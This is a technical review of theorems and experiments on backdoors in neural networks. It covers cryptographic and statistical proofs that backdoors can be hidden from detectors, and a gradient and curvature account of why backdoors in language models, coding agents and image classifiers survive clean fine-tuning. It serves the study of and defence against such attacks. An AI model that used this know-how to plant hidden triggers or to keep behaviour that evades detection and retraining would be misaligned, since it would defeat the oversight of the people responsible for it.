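Suppose a coin toss decides whether a tester receives an honest model or a backdoored one, and the tester has to guess which it is. The tester's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of honest models it flags. A tester that flags 60% of backdoored models and 40% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.2 and is right 60% of the time. In general, a tester with advantage $a$ is right $(1+a)/2$ of the time.

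Two distributions of models are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. Both adjectives have exact meanings. Let $n$ be the size of the problem, such as the length of a secret key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. An advantage is negligible if, for every power $c$, it eventually falls below $1/n^c$. For a tester $A$ that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, the condition is

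$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big| \le n^{-\omega(1)},$$

where $h$ is an honest model, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and the right-hand side is shorthand for a negligible quantity.

The definition has to limit the tester's time, because a tester with unlimited time could try every key. A 128-bit key has about $3\times10^{38}$ values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about $10^{19}$ years. However, the definition describes what happens as $n$ grows, so it does not quantify a tester's chances against a network of a given size.

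### Testing the answers and reading the weights

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who replaces an honest training algorithm with a procedure that produces a model and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can flip the model's answer by slightly changing the input. The change may differ between inputs, whereas a pixel patch is the same on every image. The paper calls the backdoor undetectable if, for every data distribution, the attacker's models are indistinguishable from the honest algorithm's.

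In the black-box version, the tester can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. In the white-box version, the tester receives the model's full description, including every weight. White-box undetectability is the stronger property, since anyone with the weights can also run the model.

A backdoor that satisfies either definition cannot noticeably lower accuracy on clean data, because a tester could efficiently measure the drop and use it to distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one.

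### The black-box theorem

The black-box result applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most of modern cryptography relies on this assumption or a stronger one.

The proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone can check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoored model can agree with the original on every input that does not contain a valid signature. To find a disagreement, a tester would have to forge a signature, and even someone who reads the backdoored model's weights cannot do this efficiently. Seeing other people's triggered inputs does not help either, a property the paper calls non-replicability.

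This is a much stronger guarantee of clean-input consistency than a low average loss. It covers every input a tester can efficiently find, including inputs chosen after seeing thousands of the model's earlier answers.

The backdoored network has extra parts that check signatures, so the theorem does not guarantee that the change to the model is small. Someone who inspects the weights may recognise these parts. Adding them is closer to adding a neuron than to adjusting existing weights.

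### White-box theorems for random features

For the stronger definition, Goldwasser and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random. Training adjusts only the output weights. In the random Fourier features method, each hidden unit applies a cosine to a random combination of the inputs.

For this method, they prove that a white-box undetectable backdoor exists if certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems are to find approximately shortest vectors in it. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. An efficient test for the backdoor would therefore give an efficient way to solve them.

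The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that the training was correct would therefore not protect a user unless it also covered the source of randomness. The theorem also allows training methods that make the output layer robust to small input changes. The resulting classifier looks like a robust one to every efficient tester, yet the attacker can flip its answer on any input that satisfies a margin condition, meaning that the classifier's score is not too close to zero.

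The trigger here is a fixed pattern, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can reuse it. For inputs with $d$ coordinates and any whole number $c$, the pattern alters at most $d^{1/c}$ coordinates and has length $2d^{1/(2c)}$. With 10,000 coordinates, $c=2$ gives at most 100 altered coordinates and a length of 20, while $c=4$ gives at most 10 and a length of about 6.3. The proof that the pattern stays hidden relies on a problem in only $d^{1/c}$ dimensions being hard, but lattice problems in 10 dimensions are easy. At a fixed network size, a less conspicuous trigger therefore has weaker protection, even though the theorem's guarantee is the same for every $c$.

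Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) tried the idea at finite size in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their statistical tests of weights and outputs found no difference between backdoored and clean models. This is weaker than a proof, since a test they did not run might find a difference. By default they also used an approximation to the distribution in the theorem, and they did not reproduce the argument from lattice problems. The experiment supports the claim that such models can exist in ordinary numerical code, but it cannot establish how large a network must be before detection becomes infeasible.

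The other white-box result concerns random ReLU networks and rests on the planted clique conjecture. This conjecture is about random graphs in which each pair of points has an even chance of being joined. It holds that no efficient algorithm can tell whether someone has secretly joined every pair of points in a group much smaller than the square root of the total number of points. The conjecture is connected to networks through sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of detecting extra spread in random vectors along a hidden direction with few non-zero coordinates. The backdoor can turn negative answers into positive ones but not the reverse, and the paper only sketches the proof that it works.

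### What the persistence theorem proves

In the same paper, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a theorem about later training for networks of threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted input reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. Every such network has an equivalent one, larger by a constant factor and one layer deeper, in which the gradient is exactly zero. Gradient descent therefore does not change any of the equivalent network's weights, for any loss and any number of steps.

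This theorem is less relevant to ordinary fine-tuning than it sounds. A threshold unit's output is flat except where it jumps, so gradient descent cannot train these networks in the usual way. The whole network is also frozen under the theorem, so a user who fine-tuned it for a new task would see no improvement, whereas Kurita and colleagues' backdoor survived while BERT learned its new task. Finally, the proof covers only losses that depend on the weights through the network's output, so weight decay would still change the weights.

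The paper argues informally that the backdoor can survive further training. On clean inputs, the part of the network that checks signatures outputs a negative value, which a final ReLU or threshold turns into zero. The gradients for that part then vanish, while the rest of the network can go on learning. Since no user can efficiently produce a valid signature, no user's data will disturb the checking part.

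Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the white-box backdoors can persist when gradient descent updates the random hidden weights. The theorem for Fourier features does show that retraining only the output weights will not remove the backdoor, whatever data the user trains on, as long as the training method meets the margin condition.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

The signature backdoor would become white-box undetectable if no one could make sense of the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) achieves this with indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that, if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient tester can tell which one a rewritten version came from.

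Their theorem shows that if one-way functions and this form of obfuscation exist, any training method followed by obfuscation can be given a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The honest models must also be obfuscated, because otherwise a tester could flag every obfuscated network. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that a company might obfuscate its models to protect trade secrets and training data, but known methods are far too slow for this, and they describe their own constructions as purely theoretical.

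The extension to language models also assumes a steganographic function, which can hide a message in ordinary-looking text. An attacker can hide a signal in a photograph by changing the least significant digits of its pixels, but text has no equivalent of such a tiny change. These results do not address how far the weights move, since obfuscation rewrites the whole network.

### Statistical closeness

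A stronger kind of hiding would defeat even a tester with unlimited time. The total variation distance between two distributions of models is the largest advantage any test can achieve in telling them apart. If the distance is 0.01, the best tester facing even odds is right at most 50.5% of the time when given one model. A tester who received 100 independently trained models from the same source could combine the evidence, so a distance of 0.01 would no longer guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden.

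*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that backdoors can be statistically undetectable in deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$. The remaining layers together neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The distance between honest and backdoored models is then at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

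By that rough estimate, a distance of 0.01 requires compression by a factor of 10,000. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, so even a first layer with a single output would not reach that factor. Compression by a factor of 20 gives a distance of 0.22, at which a tester could be right up to 61% of the time.

The secret in this theorem lets the trainer turn any input into a distant one whose output is unusually close to the original's, but it does not produce a chosen label. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network's internal representation of a visibly altered ankle boot was much closer to that of the original boot than another boot's was. This could help someone get a different image past a matching system, but it would not make a film-review classifier label every hostile review positive.

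Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find pairs of inputs that close. By their measure, the Fourier-feature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues lacks this property, because an outsider can efficiently do better than the key holder.

Whether a network contains such pairs depends only on its weights, so a tester with unlimited time could check. If the statistical distance between backdoored and honestly trained networks is 0.01, and every backdoored network contains such pairs, then at least 99% of honestly trained networks must contain them too. The weakness is therefore already present in honestly trained networks, and the trainer's only advantage is knowing where it is. An ordinary backdoor is different because the network did not give triggered inputs the planted label before the attack.

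### Hidden need not mean nearby

The theorems so far compare a backdoored model with a distribution of honest ones:

| Result | Comparison models | Assumption behind the hiding | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Models from any training procedure | One-way functions | Efficient, sees answers only |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | Networks with fresh random hidden weights | Hard lattice problems | Efficient, reads the weights |
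| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | Networks with fresh random hidden weights | Planted clique | Efficient, reads the weights |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Honest networks after obfuscation | One-way functions and obfuscation | Efficient, reads the weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Networks with a frozen random first layer | None | Unlimited time, reads the weights |

Two networks can look alike to every tester and still have very different weights. For example, two independent draws of random Gaussian weights differ by about 1.41 times the length of either one, a change of 141% in the Euclidean measure Garg and colleagues use. Their altered ResNet-56 changed by 5.65%. So a proof that a backdoored network is indistinguishable from an honestly trained one does not show that its weights are close to those of any particular honest network.

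The guarantees also assume that the tester has no original model for comparison. As with the stealth attacks, an owner who kept the original can tell that something has changed, but this doesn't settle whether a tester could recognise the change as a backdoor.

### The result nearest to a small change

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) addresses that question for pretrained image classifiers. The method alters only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, that means 5,120 of roughly 11 million weights.

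A single set of weights has no distribution, so they construct one. Their reference models are copies of the same classifier with random noise added to the weights in question. The theorem compares noisy copies that contain a backdoor with noisy copies that do not. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient tester can reliably tell them apart, even with the original weights in hand. In its general form, the sparse PCA problem is to decide whether $t$ random vectors of $d$ numbers come from

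$$\mathcal N(0, I) \quad\text{or}\quad \mathcal N(0, I+\theta vv^\top),$$

where $v$ is a secret direction with $k$ non-zero coordinates and $\theta$ is the extra variance along it. The theorem requires $\theta$ to become small compared with $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$ as $d$ grows.

This is the only one of these theorems in which a change to a given network's existing weights stays hidden from a tester who can read them, but its guarantee is weaker than the signature theorem's. The tester's advantage tends to zero at an unknown rate, which may be too slow for the advantage to count as negligible. When the attack alters several layers, the proof also depends on the earlier layers giving no useful clue to the directions hidden in later ones. The proof includes an argument that those directions are hard to recover, but this is not quite enough to prove that the models are indistinguishable.

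The choice of reference also matters. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must accept the noisy copies because they behave like the clean original. In their measurements, a noisy copy gave the same prediction as the original on between 97.17% and 99.97% of inputs. A cautious user might still reject a downloaded model with any unexplained noise, harmless or not, and the theorem does not guarantee that a backdoor would evade that policy.

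The larger problem is that the tested models are far outside the range where the proof could apply. For the ResNet-18 layer, $d$ is 512, $k$ is 22 and $t$ is 10, so $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$ is about 17. The reported values of $\theta$ for this architecture are at least 419 times $k$, or more than 9,000. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the ratio of $\theta$ to $k$ does not rise with $d$ across their three architectures, which they consider compatible with the condition. But a condition on the limit as $d$ grows does not guarantee that a backdoor is undetectable in a layer with 512 inputs. At a $\theta$ of 9,200, the change to each column of weights would typically be more than four times as long as the noise alone. A tester who had the original weights and knew the noise level could detect the backdoor by measuring the length of these changes.

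Clean accuracy also helped distinguish backdoored ResNet-18 models from noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, the original model and its noisy copies both averaged 86.8%, while the backdoored versions averaged 78.3%. Given the reported spread across ten runs, a cut-off at 85% would flag about 94% of the backdoored models and almost none of the noisy copies, if the scores are roughly normally distributed. A vision transformer's accuracy fell much less, from 97.5% to 97.3%. The three published detectors that the researchers tried had a mean advantage of 0.12, equivalent to being right 56% of the time. A simple accuracy check would have beaten them on the ResNet, so their poor results reflect the limits of those detectors.

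Where the condition does hold, hiding the backdoor makes the weight change larger. In the ResNet-18 layer, the noise in each column has a squared length of about 512 units, and the backdoor component's squared length would have to be well below 17. Noise would then make up more than 96% of the squared length of the whole change, which would be over five times as long as the backdoor component alone. The theorem shows how this longer change can conceal the short one that, according to the loss-landscape and margin accounts, can be enough to implant a backdoor.

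The proof also doesn't establish whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, and survival varied widely between networks that used the same hiding method. After 20 rounds of fine-tuning the final layers on clean data, attack success on CIFAR-10 was still above 99% in a small convolutional network and in the vision transformer, but it fell from 93.5% to 40.3% in the ResNet-18. On a dataset of house numbers, the ResNet-18's rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1%.

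### Predictions

If the hardness assumptions are right, no future detector will do much better than chance against a sufficiently large model that meets a theorem's conditions, even if the detector's designers know everything about the attack. A detector that did would also solve a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for years. Success against a particular finite model would be much less surprising, and the first step would be to check whether that model met the conditions.

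Researchers could follow up the May 2026 theorem by lowering $\theta$ step by step in one pretrained network and recording attack success, clean accuracy and the best available tester's advantage. Under this account, efficient detection should fail once $\theta$ is low enough. If the backdoor still worked at that point, the proof would begin to apply to real pretrained models, but if attack success had already collapsed, the theorem would not describe a usable backdoor in networks of that size.

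None of these theorems covers backdoors that arise from ordinary training on poisoned data, so detectors can find many such backdoors without contradicting the results. Their success would count against the cryptographic account only if someone had first proved that the weight changes left by such training are as hard to recognise as the specially chosen ones.

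## The gradient account of survival: clean training barely touches the backdoor

The networks in Goldwasser and colleagues' persistence theorem keep their backdoors because training never changes their weights. Ordinary fine-tuning does change them, so a backdoor survives only if the response to the trigger stays intact. The user's data contain no triggered inputs, so each step follows the clean loss alone and affects the backdoor only as a side effect. The size of that effect depends on how the clean gradient lines up with the backdoor's gradient and, over many steps, on how sharply the clean loss curves along the attacker's weight change.

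### The effect of one clean step

Let $G_{\text{cl}}$ and $G_{\text{bd}}$ be the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss at the altered weights. From here on, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $r$ is the ratio of triggered to clean examples in the attacker's training. A clean step changes the weights by $-\eta G_{\text{cl}}$, so to first order the backdoor loss changes by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} \approx -\eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}} .$$

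The inner product on the right is called gradient compatibility. Suppose the clean gradient is (2, 0) and the learning rate is 0.01. If the backdoor gradient is (1, 0), the clean step also lowers the backdoor loss by 0.02, which strengthens the backdoor. If it is (0, 1), the step doesn't change the backdoor loss. If it is (−1, 0), the step raises the backdoor loss by 0.02, which weakens the backdoor.

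Zhan and colleagues apply this rule to coding agents, which are language models that edit and run code. They assume a plain gradient step small enough for the straight-line approximation, and they state that the rule does not predict the whole course of training. They divide the inner product by the length of $G_{\text{bd}}$, which does not affect its sign. For ordinary backdoors, the result was −0.121 in the 3-billion-parameter model, −0.079 in the 7-billion one and −0.135 in the 30-billion one, so the rule predicts that clean training will initially weaken all three backdoors. Attack success fell sharply in all three models, though least in the 7-billion one.

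The loss-landscape account may explain the negative sign. At a minimum of the attacker's combined loss, the clean and backdoor gradients cancel, so $G_{\text{cl}} = -r\,G_{\text{bd}}$. Their inner product is then $-r\|G_{\text{bd}}\|^2$, which cannot be positive. A user who continues training on the same clean data will weaken the backdoor at the first step, but only slightly if $r$ is small. The negative values Zhan and colleagues found are consistent with this argument but don't confirm it, because they measured compatibility on different clean data and the attacker's training may not have reached an exact minimum.

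Survival also depends on the backdoor's initial strength, which Zhan and colleagues define as the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss. For a model with two possible outputs, the loss is about $e^{-m}$ when the planted output has a large margin $m$, so strength is roughly the margin that later training has to overcome in the margin account. In variants of one backdoored model whose compatibility was close to zero, attack success after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to up to 95% for the strongest. The variants did not isolate strength perfectly, but the result suggests that the sign of the compatibility is a poor predictor of survival on its own.

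### A feature that clean data never contain

A backdoor is most likely to survive when its trigger feature is zero in every clean input. In the logistic regression from the loss-landscape account, that feature could be a rare string that appears in no clean review. The clean gradient for a weight is an average of terms, each multiplied by the value of that weight's feature. For the trigger's weight every term is zero, so no amount of clean training changes it.

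Weight decay is the exception, because it shrinks every weight, even those that get no gradient from the clean data. With a decay coefficient $w$, each step multiplies the trigger's weight by $1-\eta w$. At $\eta = 0.1$ and $w = 0.0005$, 95% of the weight is left after 1,000 steps, and halving it takes about 13,900 steps.

Even so, the backdoor can fail while the trigger's weight stays the same. Suppose the ordinary words in a hostile review contribute −4 to its score and the trigger adds 9. The total is 5, which gives the review a 99.3% probability of being positive. Fine-tuning on more film reviews may make the model more confident, so that the same words contribute −10. The total then falls to −1 and the probability to 27%. Training on the correct label pushes the score for a triggered input's ordinary content away from the planted label. This can make compatibility negative even when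 the clean gradient for the trigger's weight is exactly zero.

In a deep network, a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on all clean inputs, like those in Tyukin and colleagues' stealth attacks, is the counterpart of the rare word. Its weights receive no gradient from clean data, and neither does the signature-checking part of Goldwasser and colleagues' networks. But clean training can still change the layers before the neuron. If the features that reach it change enough, the trigger may no longer activate it, or clean inputs may begin to.

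### A theorem of eventual removal

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data from the original distribution removes a backdoor if the losses are strongly convex. Strong convexity means the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount $\sigma > 0$ in every direction, so it has a single minimum and no flat directions.

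In their setting, the attacker minimises $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}$, where $\alpha$ is the poisoned share of the training data. If $\theta$ is the clean minimum and $\theta'$ the attacker's, then

$$\|\theta'-\theta\| \le \frac{\alpha\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta)\|}{\alpha\sigma_{\text{bd}} + (1-\alpha)\sigma_{\text{cl}}} ,$$

where the two values of $\sigma$ are the minimum curvatures of the backdoor and clean losses. Stochastic gradient descent then returns to the clean minimum. With a learning rate of $1/(\sigma_{\text{cl}}t)$ at step $t$, the theorem puts the number of steps needed to come within $\epsilon$ of it in proportion to $1/\epsilon$. The bound grows with the poisoned share. A corollary states that this schedule, which starts with a high learning rate and then lowers it, converges fastest.

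The proof also assumes, though the theorem does not state it, that the attacker's weights start further from the clean minimum than $(\gamma/\sigma_{\text{cl}})^2$, where $\gamma$ is an upper limit on the clean loss's curvature. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $\sigma_{\text{cl}}$ is 0.01, that distance is 10,000, far more than any small weight change. If the weights start closer, the proof's inequality instead gives a limit of $(\gamma/\sigma_{\text{cl}})^2/\epsilon$ steps, which is 100,000 in this example for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and does not depend on the amount of poison. Li and colleagues also bound the distance itself, whereas standard analyses bound the average squared distance, so the number of steps needed may grow with $1/\epsilon^2$. These problems don't undermine the conclusion that the weights eventually return, but the theorem gives little guidance on how long a small change will last.

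### Why flat directions forget slowly

The removal theorem and the rare-word example are compatible, and a quadratic model shows how. This reconciliation is an inference from the two results, not a theorem in either paper. Let the clean loss be exactly quadratic around its minimum $\theta$, with Hessian $H$, and let the attacker's shift be $\delta$. The clean gradient at $\theta+\delta$ is $H\delta$, so one step of gradient descent turns the shift into $\delta - \eta H\delta$. Along a principal direction with curvature $\lambda$, the shift shrinks by the same factor at each step, and after $t$ steps

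$$\delta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,\delta_0 .$$

The table gives the results for a learning rate of 0.1.

| Curvature $\lambda$ | Rise in clean loss for a shift of length 1 | Share of the shift left after 1,000 steps | Steps to halve the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | practically 0 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 37% | 693 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 90% | 6,900 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 99% | 69,000 |

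Strong convexity guarantees that every $\lambda$ is above zero, so every part of the shift eventually disappears. In the rare-word example, the curvature is exactly zero and the trigger's weight never changes. Most real cases presumably lie between these extremes, so clean training would eventually remove the backdoor, but the user stops first.

The flatness that hides a shift therefore also slows its removal. A shift of length $s$ in a single principal direction raises the clean loss by $c = \tfrac12\lambda s^2$, and clean training needs about $0.35\,s^2/(\eta c)$ steps to halve the shift. For a given length, a shift that raises the clean loss a hundredth as much lasts a hundred times as long. For a given increase in clean loss, a longer shift lies in a flatter direction and lasts longer, so small size alone does not make a weight change more durable.

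The two-weight network from the loss-landscape account shows what happens when a backdoor depends on both steep and flat directions. Its curvature is 1 along the steep axis and 0.01 along the flat one. After 1,000 steps of clean training at a learning rate of 0.1, a shift along the steep axis has vanished, while one along the flat axis retains 37% of its effect on the backdoor loss. With the "mostly steep" gradient, each weight initially contributed half the effect, so about 18% of the total remains. Because the steep half disappears almost at once, a backdoor can weaken quickly at first and then hardly change for a long time.

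A higher learning rate speeds up the decay, but gradient descent on a quadratic diverges along the steepest direction if $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$. If the largest curvature is 100, the learning rate must stay below 0.02, and a shift along a direction with curvature 0.01 needs at least 3,500 steps to halve. Weight decay acts like a little extra curvature in every direction. At a curvature of 0.0001, a decay coefficient of 0.0005 reduces the share of the shift left after 1,000 steps from 99% to 94%, if the affected weights were originally zero.

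### Guarantees for a single update

In the quadratic model, a backdoor lasts because clean training hardly moves the weights that carry it. A backdoor could also last because clean training reinforces it, and two other papers give conditions under which this happens.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, consider an update of length at most $\Delta$ that does not raise the clean loss. They assume bounded gradients and a limit on how fast the losses can change. Their bound is

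$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta'+\delta\theta) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta') + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon\,\Delta\,G\cos\varphi ,$$

where $\delta\theta$ is the update, $G$ limits the length of the gradients, $\varphi$ is the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients, and $\beta$ and $\upsilon$ are positive constants. Better alignment gives a lower bound on how bad the backdoor loss can become. However, the paper does not give a value for $\upsilon$, so the bound yields no number for a real model. The angle also compares gradients with respect to the last layer's internal representations of the text, whereas the first-order rule requires gradients with respect to the weights.

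A companion theorem bounds the difference between the two losses by a constant times $\sqrt{2-2\cos\varphi}$. As stated, it cannot hold in general, because it implies that the losses are equal whenever the gradients are parallel. For example, in a two-class softmax layer, two inputs with the same target label have parallel gradients with respect to the layer's input, whatever the model's confidence. But the loss is 0.11 when the model assigns that label a probability of 90% and 0.51 when it assigns 60%.

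Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, study models such as CLIP, which represent images and captions in a shared feature space. Their alignment theorem uses two distances in that space. Let $m$ be the distance between the average features of the target class and those of other classes, and let $\varepsilon$ be a limit on the distance between the average features of triggered images and those of the target class. The theorem states that the clean and backdoor gradients do not oppose each other if

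$$m > \kappa\,\varepsilon .$$

$\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix describing how strongly weight changes move the features. In plain terms, if the model represents triggered images almost like real members of the target class, training that keeps the class together also keeps the triggered images in it.

The condition may be hard to meet. With $m = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\kappa$ must be below 10, but this ratio can be far larger in a network with many nearly flat directions. The theorem also assumes the smallest eigenvalue is positive. Its proof replaces the real gradients in feature space with differences between class averages, whereas ordinary clean training acts on every class at once.

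Liang and colleagues then bound the effect of one clean step, keeping the curvature term that the first-order rule leaves out:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} \le -\eta\,G_{\text{bd}}^{\top}G_{\text{cl}} + \tfrac12\kappa_{\text{bd}}\,\eta^2\|G_{\text{cl}}\|^2 .$$

The constant $\kappa_{\text{bd}}$ is the largest curvature of the backdoor loss along the step, which must stay inside a region where another training loss is small. A separate stability theorem bounds the curvature of that other loss there. The paper applies this bound to the backdoor loss too, although the two losses are different functions.

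Liang and colleagues conclude that clean fine-tuning does not reduce attack success when the gradients are aligned and the learning rate is small enough. For a single step, that conclusion requires strictly positive compatibility. Their alignment theorem also allows zero compatibility, which leaves only the curvature term, so the bound allows the backdoor loss to rise at any learning rate.

### From one step to thousands

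A bound for one step gives little assurance about a full training run, because the small rises it permits can add up. Suppose that the clean gradient has length 1, the backdoor gradient has length 0.1, the cosine between them is 0.2 and $\kappa_{\text{bd}}$ is 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, Liang and colleagues' bound allows the backdoor loss to rise by up to 0.0003. If the same figures held for 3,000 steps, the total permitted rise would be 0.9, enough to reduce the probability of the planted output from nearly 100% to 41%. A learning rate below 0.004 would rule out a rise at the first step, but the gradients change as the weights move, so each later step would need its own check.

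In an experiment by Cui and colleagues, the sign rule gave a wrong prediction. One backdoor in a half-billion-parameter language model had a gradient cosine similarity of 0.20, so clean training should have strengthened it. Instead, its attack success fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning on film reviews. Another backdoor, with a similarity of 0.60, stayed at 100%. Cui and colleagues describe the lower value as a conflict between the tasks, but under their own theory a positive similarity is not a conflict. The backdoor with the higher similarity survived better, which supports the idea that alignment matters. But the drop to 70% is evidence against using one initial measurement, taken on internal representations, to predict a whole run.

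The quadratic model does better on some of the evidence from longer training. Li and colleagues updated image classifiers repeatedly on clean data and found that raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 made the backdoors disappear after the first update, while raising the number of passes through the data from 5 to 20 had a limited effect. This is consistent with the quadratic model, in which only the product of learning rate and steps matters while $\eta\lambda$ is small, because the learning rate rose a hundredfold and the number of passes only fourfold. If 90% of a shift survived at the original settings, multiplying the product by four would leave 66%, and multiplying it by a hundred would leave almost nothing.

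The high learning rate also reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 60% after 15 updates, compared with 92% at the lower rate. This would be expected if the steps were too large for the steep directions. A schedule that raised the learning rate to 0.5 and then lowered it to zero kept accuracy at 91% and still removed most backdoors in a single update.

In Li and colleagues' image classifiers, backdoor survival improved at first as the poisoned share of the data grew, then declined and eventually reached zero. The decline fits neither their theorem nor the quadratic model, which both suggest that more poisoned data should make a backdoor last longer. One possible reason is that, when clean examples are scarce, the attacker's training changes the weights more along steep directions, and later clean training quickly reverses those changes. Nobody has measured whether this happened.

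The data matter as well as the number of steps. In Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, 800 extra steps on familiar clean data lowered attack success only from 17% to 16%, but 3,100 steps on new data lowered it to 2%. Once a model fits its training data, the clean gradient is small, so the weights hardly move. New data supply a new gradient. The comparison is imperfect because the runs differed in length, and because the familiar data came from successful attempts at coding tasks while the new data came from failed ones.

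A new task can also change the curvature. A direction that was flat for film reviews may be steep for computer code, and then the earlier Hessian no longer predicts how long the shift will last. Li and colleagues found that networks forgot backdoors sooner when the data changed more, for example when handwritten digits were rotated further, but their theorem does not cover this case.

Cui and colleagues took a backdoored model that had learned to classify film reviews and trained it on mathematics and programming. Attack success fell to 67%, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 81%. When they mixed some clean reviews into the new training, attack success was 100% and accuracy was 88%. The backdoor thus weakened along with the task the attacker had tied it to.

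Replacing the output layer can disable a backdoor without changing any of the weights that carry it. Liang and colleagues tested a CLIP model with a simple patch backdoor of the kind Gu and colleagues introduced. Attack success on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, was 97% with the original method of classification and 0.19% with a new linear classifier trained on the model's frozen features. The features must have responded to the patch exactly as before, but the new classifier did not map that response to the planted label. If a user trains the whole network, a randomly initialised output layer also sends the earlier layers gradients that have little to do with how their features matched the old output layer.

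Flatness gives the backdoor much less protection under adaptive optimizers such as Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so a weight whose clean gradient is tiny but consistent can move about as fast as one whose gradient is large. If random variation between batches dominates, and its variance is proportional to curvature as Xie and colleagues argue, the rate of decay depends on the square root of $\lambda$. The backdoor would then decay only ten times more slowly along a direction a hundred times flatter. A weight with a gradient of exactly zero still moves only through weight decay.

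Adam also limits how far any weight can move to roughly the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning had a sum of 0.15 and cut attack success sharply. The reinforcement learning that followed had a sum of at most 0.000075, and in their main test it changed the attack success of ordinary backdoors by no more than one percentage point. The backdoors may have survived reinforcement learning because the weights barely moved, regardless of how compatible the gradients were.

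### Predictions

For plain gradient descent with small steps, the quadratic model predicts that doubling the learning rate and halving the number of steps leaves the same share of a backdoor intact. Researchers could test this by varying the learning rate and the number of steps while keeping their product fixed. If fewer, larger steps removed much more of the backdoor, slow decay in flat directions would not be the main explanation, and the random movement of large steps out of the original basin would be a better candidate.

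More specifically, clean fine-tuning should remove the steep parts of the attacker's shift first, so what survives should lie in increasingly flat directions. To test this on a small network, researchers could split the shift into the principal directions of the clean Hessian before fine-tuning and calculate how much of each part should remain. If clean training removed the flat parts as quickly as the steep ones, the quadratic model would be wrong for that network. With Adam, the rate of removal should depend less on curvature.

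Under the gradient account, a backdoor's survival when the model is trained on a new task depends on the curvature of the new loss along the attacker's shift and on how compatible the new gradient is with the backdoor. A task that looks very different from the original may leave the shift intact if neither task uses the trigger's features, while a closely related task may remove it by using them often. If general similarity between tasks predicted survival better than these two measurements did, the gradient account would be missing something important about how networks forget.

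## Is the small size of the change a cause or a by-product?

On the gradient account, the length of the attacker's shift matters less than its direction, since a longer shift in a flatter direction can disturb clean outputs less and outlast a shorter one. Zhang and colleagues give length a larger role, reporting that backdoors close to the original weights are harder to detect and remove than distant ones. On a rival view, closeness is a by-product of how attackers train, because almost any short tuning run ends near its starting point, whatever the model learns. Something else about nearby backdoors would then make them hard to detect and remove.

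### Near and distant backdoors

Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to implant a backdoor in ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, and measured the Euclidean distance between the backdoored and clean weights. When they tuned the clean network on 640 images, the distance was 1.51 and the attack success rate was 97.63%. With the full training set, the distance was 2.11 and the success rate was 99.35%. When they started from random weights instead, the distance was 44.10 and the success rate was 99.57%, so a backdoor does not require a small weight change.

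Much of the 44.10 distance may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Two networks that start from different random weights usually end far apart even if both are clean. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) found that models on the straight line between two separately trained versions of DistilGPT-2, a small language model, failed at basic language tasks. Zhang and colleagues used a second clean ResNet-34 in another experiment, but they do not report its distance from the original, which would show how much the backdoor added.

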